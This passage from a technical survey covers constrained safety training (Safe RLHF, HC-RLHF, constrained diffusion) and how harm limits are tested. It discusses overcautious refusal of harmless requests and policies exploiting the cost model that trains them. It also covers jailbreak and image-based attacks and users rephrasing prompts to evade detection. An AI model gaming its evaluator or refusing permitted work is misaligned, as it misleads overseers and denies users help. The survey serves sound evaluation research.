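| The distribution of images | The model stays close to a chosen dataset | Yes, within the allowed distance |
| The expected reward | The average safety score reaches a threshold | Yes |
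| Each image | Every finished image passes a test | No |

Khalafi, Ding and Ribeiro (2024), in *Constrained Diffusion Models via Dual Training*, constrain the distribution. They want a model π that reproduces its training data, q, without neglecting other datasets q₁, q₂ and so on:

minimise KL(q ‖ π) subject to KL(qᵢ ‖ π) ≤ bᵢ for every i

Apart from constants, each KL term is the average of −log π over one dataset. Adding the terms with multipliers λᵢ therefore has the same effect as training on a blend of the datasets, and the best model is

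π = (q + λ₁q₁ + λ₂q₂ + …)/(1 + λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

If q₁ is the only extra dataset and has no images in common with q, its share of the blend is e^(−b₁). With a limit of b₁ = 1.39, a quarter of the generated images come from q₁, and the multiplier is 1/3. In practice, training alternates between fitting the model to the current blend and raising a dataset's multiplier when the denoising error on that dataset is too high.

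The experiments tested fairness to underrepresented groups and used neither text prompts nor a reward. The constrained models generated rare classes more often, and their Fréchet inception distance improved from 15.9 to 13.4 on handwritten digits, from 19.6 to 11.6 on celebrity faces and from 36.0 to 27.3 on ten classes of photographs. In another test, a model trained without the digit 9 then learned to generate it. The model kept generating the other digits when constrained, whereas it soon overfitted to the new digit without a constraint.

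In principle, the same constraint could limit harm. If q₁ contained only safe images, keeping the KL divergence within b would ensure that at least a fraction e^(−b) of the model's output was safe, or 95% when b is 0.05. But the KL divergence also includes every other difference between the model and the dataset, and for detailed pictures those differences would probably make such a small limit impossible to meet.

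A constraint on expected reward is closer to Safe RLHF. *Composition and Alignment of Diffusion Models using Constrained Learning* (Khalafi, Hounie et al., 2025) covers both fine-tuning a model for rewards and combining several pretrained models. For fine-tuning, its framework minimises the KL divergence from the pretrained model while requiring each average reward to reach its own threshold. μ-PPO swaps the objective and the constraint in the same way for language models. For given multipliers, the best diffusion model has the same exponential form as the best policy for text.

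The KL divergence is easier to handle here than one might expect. Over a whole denoising path it is a sum with one term per step,

E‖μ_new − μ_old‖²/(2σₜ²)

and this sum can never be smaller than the divergence between the finished images. With one threshold for safety and another for prompt alignment, an engineer would have a multiplier for each.

This framework is closer to Safe RLHF than the other training methods here, but it sets a minimum for helpfulness, whereas Safe RLHF maximises helpfulness under a limit on harm. DDPO and SafeDiffusion-R1 maximise a reward without a multiplier, the 2024 method uses multipliers but no reward, and D3PO uses neither.

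Constraining each image requires a prediction of how it will turn out. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) trains a small network, h, to estimate the probability that a noisy image will pass a yes-or-no test when finished. The training examples are finished images with pass or fail labels and added noise, so training never runs the diffusion model. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each next step, given that the finished image will pass:

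π(zₜ₋₁ | zₜ, pass) = π(zₜ₋₁ | zₜ)·h(zₜ₋₁)/h(zₜ)

Suppose two next steps are equally likely, and their chances of passing are 0.9 and 0.3. The current chance of passing is the average, 0.6, so the rule changes the steps' probabilities to 0.75 and 0.25. At the last step h is either 1 or 0, so the rule gives a failing image zero probability. The sampler approximates the rule by shifting each prediction in the direction that raises log h fastest.

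The network also learns from images that fail the test, which matters because only 6.1% of the labelled images for Stable Diffusion passed. To apply two tests at once, the method adds their shifts. With both weights set to 1, this is exact only if the two test results are independent given the noisy image.

The result is only as good as h and its labels. If the labels miss a type of harm, h will let it through, as a faulty cost model would. The underlying model also stays the same, which is an objection Kumar and colleagues make to output filters. It applies here too, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without h.

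## Testing whether the trained model keeps within the limit

After a successful run, the average cost in the training log is below the limit. That average is calculated on the training prompts, using the cost model that the policy learned to satisfy, so it is weak evidence of how the model will behave in use. Someone deciding whether to release the model needs six further checks. The table starts with those that take the least effort, because a model that fails an early check does not need the rest.

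| Check | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Cost on held-out prompts | The model keeps within the limit, when it has only learned to handle the training prompts |
| An evaluator not used in training | Harm has fallen, when the policy has learned to exploit the cost model |
| Human labels | The measured harm rate is right, when the evaluator misses harm or raises false alarms |
| Prompts written to provoke failure | The model withstands attacks, when testers asked only ordinary questions |
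| Refusals of harmless requests | The model recognises harm, when it refuses anything that looks risky |
| Helpfulness at equal measured harm | One training method is better, when it has only made a different trade-off |

### Held-out prompts, a second judge and human labels

Held-out prompts must not be used for training or for choosing the limit, step size or checkpoint. Girgis and colleagues' mathematics policies, for example, met every requirement in training but fell short on new problems.

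A separate evaluator matters because a faulty score can make a limit look satisfied. Han demonstrated this by cubing the harm probabilities that the constraint used, which keeps the ranking of responses but lowers the average. The average on training responses was 5%, although a separate judge labelled about 20% of them harmful. Because 5% was below the 10% limit, the multiplier fell to zero in all three runs. The judge then found harm in 12.2% of responses to held-out attacks, no better than after training without a limit.

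An evaluator used to train one policy is also poorly suited to comparing that policy with others. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* used its own cost model to compare policies on 120 jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. It reports 106 safe responses from its own policy and 22 from Safe RLHF's, but only its own policy had been trained against that cost model. *SafeEvo* (2026), a study of how safety training changes language models, instead uses Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, and keeps every evaluation dataset out of training.

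Even separate evaluators can disagree about whether a model meets its limit. For one of Han's models, a judge that read only the text classified 7.1% of responses as harmful, while a judge that also saw the images classified 12.6% as harmful. Whether the model meets a 10% limit therefore depends on the judge. Han had one person label 200 responses from the whole experiment without seeing either judge's verdicts, and those labels implied a rate of 8.2% for this model.

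The human sample must include responses that the evaluator did not flag. In Han's audit, the text judge flagged 9.9% of responses, and the annotator considered 81% of those harmful, or about 8% of all responses. But the annotator considered 11.2% of all responses harmful, which means about 3.5% of the unflagged responses were also harmful by the annotator's judgment.

Reviewing only the responses that an evaluator approves can hide how many safe responses it rejects. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, two cost models scored the same 1,000 responses from Safe RLHF. The older model approved only 86 of the responses that people considered safe, while the newer one approved 714. Reviewing approvals alone would not have shown this difference, because people agreed with 91.5% of the older model's approvals and 90.8% of the newer one's.

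### Attacks, refusals and helpfulness

Testers should report each type of attack separately and keep some types out of training. Han's safest version gave harmful responses to 4.8% of the main held-out attacks but to 12.8% of the image-based attacks in HADES. Attackers can also retry a prompt, and when Han sampled three responses to each prompt from a model trained with corrected scores, at least one was harmful for 10.3% of the prompts.

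A model can pass all of these checks by refusing too much. Han gave the untrained model a written instruction to decline harmful requests, which lowered harm to 5.0%, about as low as the best training achieved. But the instructed model refused 25% of 100 harmless queries that look risky, while the trained model refused 4%. On a larger set of 400 harmless queries that included those 100, the instructed model refused only 7.3%, because the other queries were easier. Refusal tests therefore need harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as those in XSTest. They also need enough of these requests to give a precise estimate, since 4 refusals in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 10%.

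To compare training methods fairly, engineers should train each one at several limits, measure harm with the same separate judge, and compare helpfulness where the harm rates match. In Han's experiments, limits of 20%, 10% and 5% on harm led to measured harm rates of 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5% on held-out attacks. If each method were trained at only one limit, the differences between methods would therefore mostly reflect the limits chosen.

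At matched harm rates, the adjustable multiplier's benefit in Han's experiment was in finding a good weight on harm, and a fixed weight worked about as well once that weight was known. With the weight fixed at 2, the multiplier's peak in the constrained run, the model had a harm rate of 8.1%, statistically indistinguishable from the constrained run's 7.6% under a 10% limit. With the weight fixed at 1.42, where the multiplier finally settled, the harm rate was 12.0%.

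### How many clean responses are enough

Suppose each response has the same probability p of being harmful, independently of the others. The chance of finding no harm in n responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. It therefore takes about 300 clean responses to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%.

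A test that requires no failures in the sample rejects many models that meet the limit. With a larger sample, testers can allow a few failures and keep the same confidence, provided that they decide in advance how many to allow.

| Harmful responses allowed | Responses needed to show a rate below 1% | Chance that a model with a true rate of 0.5% passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
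| 3 | 773 | 46% |

The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent random draws from the requests the model will receive. If 300 prompts consist of 30 rewordings of each of 10 requests, they may provide only as much evidence as 10 independent responses, for which the upper bound is 26%. A bound calculated from ordinary prompts also doesn't apply to deliberate attacks.

Another assumption is that the judge catches every harmful response. Han's text judge caught 72% of the responses that the human annotator labelled harmful. With such a judge, finding no flags in 300 responses would show only that the true rate of harmful responses is below about 1.4%. If the judge missed 90% of harmful responses, the bound would be about 10%.

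The bound holds only for one test of one model. Suppose a team tests ten checkpoints on 300 fresh responses each and releases the first with a clean result. If every checkpoint has a true rate of 1%, the chance that at least one passes is 40%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the team could require about 530 clean responses from each checkpoint. It is simplest to choose the final model first and then use the test prompts once.

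### HC-RLHF

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, build a statistical test into the training procedure. Their method, HC-RLHF, splits the prompts into a training set and a safety set. It trains a candidate model on the first, tests it on the second, and returns the model only if it passes.

During training, the constraint is deliberately pessimistic:

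average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ limit

The margin K allows for the small batches used to estimate the cost, and for the optimism that comes from checking the same training data again and again. It is

K = 4t/√B + 2t′/√n

where B is the batch size, n is the number of safety prompts, and t and t′ come from Student's t distribution. Both are about 1.3 when the permitted probability of failure is 10%, as in the experiments. With 128 responses in a batch and 4,000 safety prompts, K is about 0.5. If costs have a standard deviation of 10 and the limit is 0, training therefore aims for an average cost of −5 or lower. A multiplier enforces this stricter constraint as usual.

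Including the standard deviation in training also weakens but does not remove the incentive to offset harmful responses with extremely safe ones. With these numbers, lowering a response's cost helps only until the cost is 20 points below the average, because beyond that the extra spread outweighs the benefit.

The safety test uses a much smaller margin, because the candidate has never seen the safety prompts:

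average cost + t′ × standard deviation / √n ≤ limit

In the example, the margin is 0.2, so a candidate with an average cost of −0.3 passes and one with −0.1 fails. The printed algorithm compares the average cost plus the margin with zero whatever the limit is, which is correct only when the limit is zero. With a limit of −4, it would pass a model whose average cost was −1, which is over the limit.

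When a candidate fails, HC-RLHF returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. This outcome counts as safe in the theory, and Chittepu and colleagues suggest that the user could return to the base model, but the test provides no evidence that the base model meets the limit. Retraining and testing again on the same safety prompts would also weaken the guarantee, for the same reason that testing many checkpoints does.

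### What HC-RLHF achieved

The experiments compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF on three small language models, using the same reward and cost models for both methods. The wins and losses below come from GPT-4o-mini's judgements on 100 new prompts.

| Starting model | Safe responses, by the cost model | Helpfulness wins and losses | Harmlessness wins and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 98–99% | Not reported | Not reported |
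| Qwen2.5-3B | 97–98% | 57 and 29 | 49 and 33 |
| LLaMa3.2-3B | 99% | 55 and 30 | 46 and 29 |

Chittepu and colleagues omit GPT-4o-mini's results for Qwen2-1.5B because those results followed a similar trend. The leads in helpfulness are clear, but those in harmlessness are small enough to arise by chance more than one time in twenty.

Much of HC-RLHF's gain in helpfulness may come from replacing PPO with REINFORCE, as RAD also does. The constraint does not explain the gain, because a stricter limit only rules out policies and so cannot raise the best achievable reward.

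In another experiment on LLaMa3.2-3B, the researchers trained one model per method at each of five limits. Safe RLHF met the limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. This supports the idea that a margin in training helps a model meet its limit on new prompts, but the evidence is weak because each method had only one run per limit.

### What the guarantee covers

Under the theorem, the probability that HC-RLHF returns a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most 10%. A model that passes the test may still have less than a 90% chance of being within the limit. If every candidate were slightly over the limit, nearly 10% of them could pass, and all of those would be over it.

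The researchers tested the guarantee by running HC-RLHF 30 times on Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 training examples resampled from the same data each time. It never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the runs were independent, zero failures in 30 would give an upper bound of 9.5% on the failure rate, just below the promised 10%. But every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe model.

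The guarantee covers only the average learned cost. If the cost model fails to detect a type of harm, the safety test will fail to detect it too, and adding more prompts will only make the estimate of the faulty score more precise. Chittepu and colleagues also trained their cost model on pairwise comparisons alone, without the safe and unsafe labels that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. The limit of zero and the shares of safe responses in the table therefore have no fixed meaning in terms of human judgement.

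The theorem also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts as the safety set contains. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase requests to avoid detection and that harmful prompts may become more common.

The safety test is still useful, and it does not depend on how engineers trained the model. Engineers could apply it to a model trained with Safe RLHF, or use human labels instead of the learned cost. For example, if people find at most 38 harmful responses in a random sample of 1,000, the true rate of harmful responses is below 5% with 95% confidence. This bound is easier to interpret than a limit on the learned cost, and errors in the cost model do not affect it.

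### How researchers have tested these methods

Most evidence for constrained training comes from tests on small models, scored by the cost models that guided their training. The table covers eight methods tested on harmful requests.

| Method | Parameters in the policy | Tested with the cost model from training | Other judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 7 billion | With a refitted version | People, GPT-4 |
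| One-shot dualisation | 7 billion | Yes | GPT-4 |
| RePO | 3 and 7 billion | Yes | GPT-4o |
| Optimistic primal-dual | 7 billion | Yes | None |
| HC-RLHF | 1.5 and 3 billion | Yes | GPT-4o-mini |
| RAD | 3 billion | Yes | GPT-4o-mini |
| CS-RLHF | 7 billion | Yes, for some results | People, WildGuard |
| Han's method | 2 billion | No | Qwen3.8-Max, an image-reading judge, one person |

Six of the eight papers report safety results from the same cost model that guided training, and only three include human labels. Han comes closest to a separate evaluation, though the main judge also supplied labels for correcting the training scores. When Han used another model's labels for the correction, harm was 6.6% instead of 6.1%, so this overlap probably mattered little.

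The tests also share much of their data. BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF are public collections of responses labelled for helpfulness and harm, and the teams that built them overlap with the one behind Safe RLHF. HC-RLHF and RAD both used BeaverTails. For RAD, Chittepu and colleagues used it to train the reward and cost models and as the source of their main test prompts. *MidPO* (2025), which proposes a different way to balance safety and helpfulness, trained all its baselines, including Safe RLHF, on PKU-SafeRLHF. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* fine-tuned a model with only 70 million parameters on the same collection, using a cost model also trained on it. If the annotators missed a type of harm, most of these studies would miss it too.

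Independent comparisons are scarce. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) used both collections to compare four established training methods, none of which sets a limit on cost. The other comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival method.

The most striking of these appears in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025), which re-ran several methods with their official scripts and used GPT-4 to judge the responses. The first three result columns give the share of prompts that produced harmful responses, so lower is better. The last two give scores for general chat and mathematics.

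| Model | PKU-SafeRLHF | HarmBench | JailbreakBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 3.3% | 7.5% | 2.0% | 96.2% | 75.4% |
| After Safe RLHF | 6.5% | 41.3% | 16.3% | 52.6% | 51.7% |
| After one-shot dualisation | 3.4% | 6.8% | 2.7% | 95.7% | 75.0% |
| After PeCAN | 3.2% | 8.8% | 2.3% | 88.5% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 3.0% | 13.8% | 3.0% | 94.4% | 81.7% |
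| After Safe RLHF | 3.9% | 32.3% | 25.0% | 57.0% | 75.3% |
| After one-shot dualisation | 3.5% | 17.8% | 2.0% | 95.3% | 81.7% |
| After PeCAN | 3.6% | 18.5% | 5.7% | 94.4% | 82.9% |

Safe RLHF made both models much more vulnerable to attacks, even though harm rose by only a few points on its own project's test prompts. This is a strong reason to test on unfamiliar attacks.

It is weaker evidence against Safe RLHF itself, because both starting models, unlike Alpaca-7B, had already been through safety training. If they met the limit from the start, the multiplier would have fallen and training would have mostly pursued helpfulness. Training Llama3 with DPO on helpfulness alone did even more damage, raising its HarmBench rate to 57.3%. But the same training barely affected Qwen2.5, so this explanation does not fit both models. The collapse in general chat suggests that the scripts' settings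 may have suited these models badly. Records of the average cost and the multiplier during training would help distinguish these explanations.

None of these studies repeats Safe RLHF's three rounds with new annotators and new red-team prompts, so the evidence for the large drop in harmful responses that Safe RLHF reported still comes from the original team's experiment.

### What developers have described

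Some large developers have described separate signals for safety and helpfulness. Chittepu and colleagues cite DeepMind's 2022 work on dialogue agents and OpenAI's rule-based rewards as examples of adding the signals together. They list Meta's Llama 2 (2023) among the systems that used a safety model as a constraint, but mention no numerical limit or multiplier. Meta's later mixture of judges applies pass-or-fail conditions to individual responses.

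These accounts date from 2022 to 2024, so they don't cover how developers combined the two signals in models released in 2025 and 2026, or whether any developer trained with an explicit limit and a multiplier. Only the developers' own training documents could show this.
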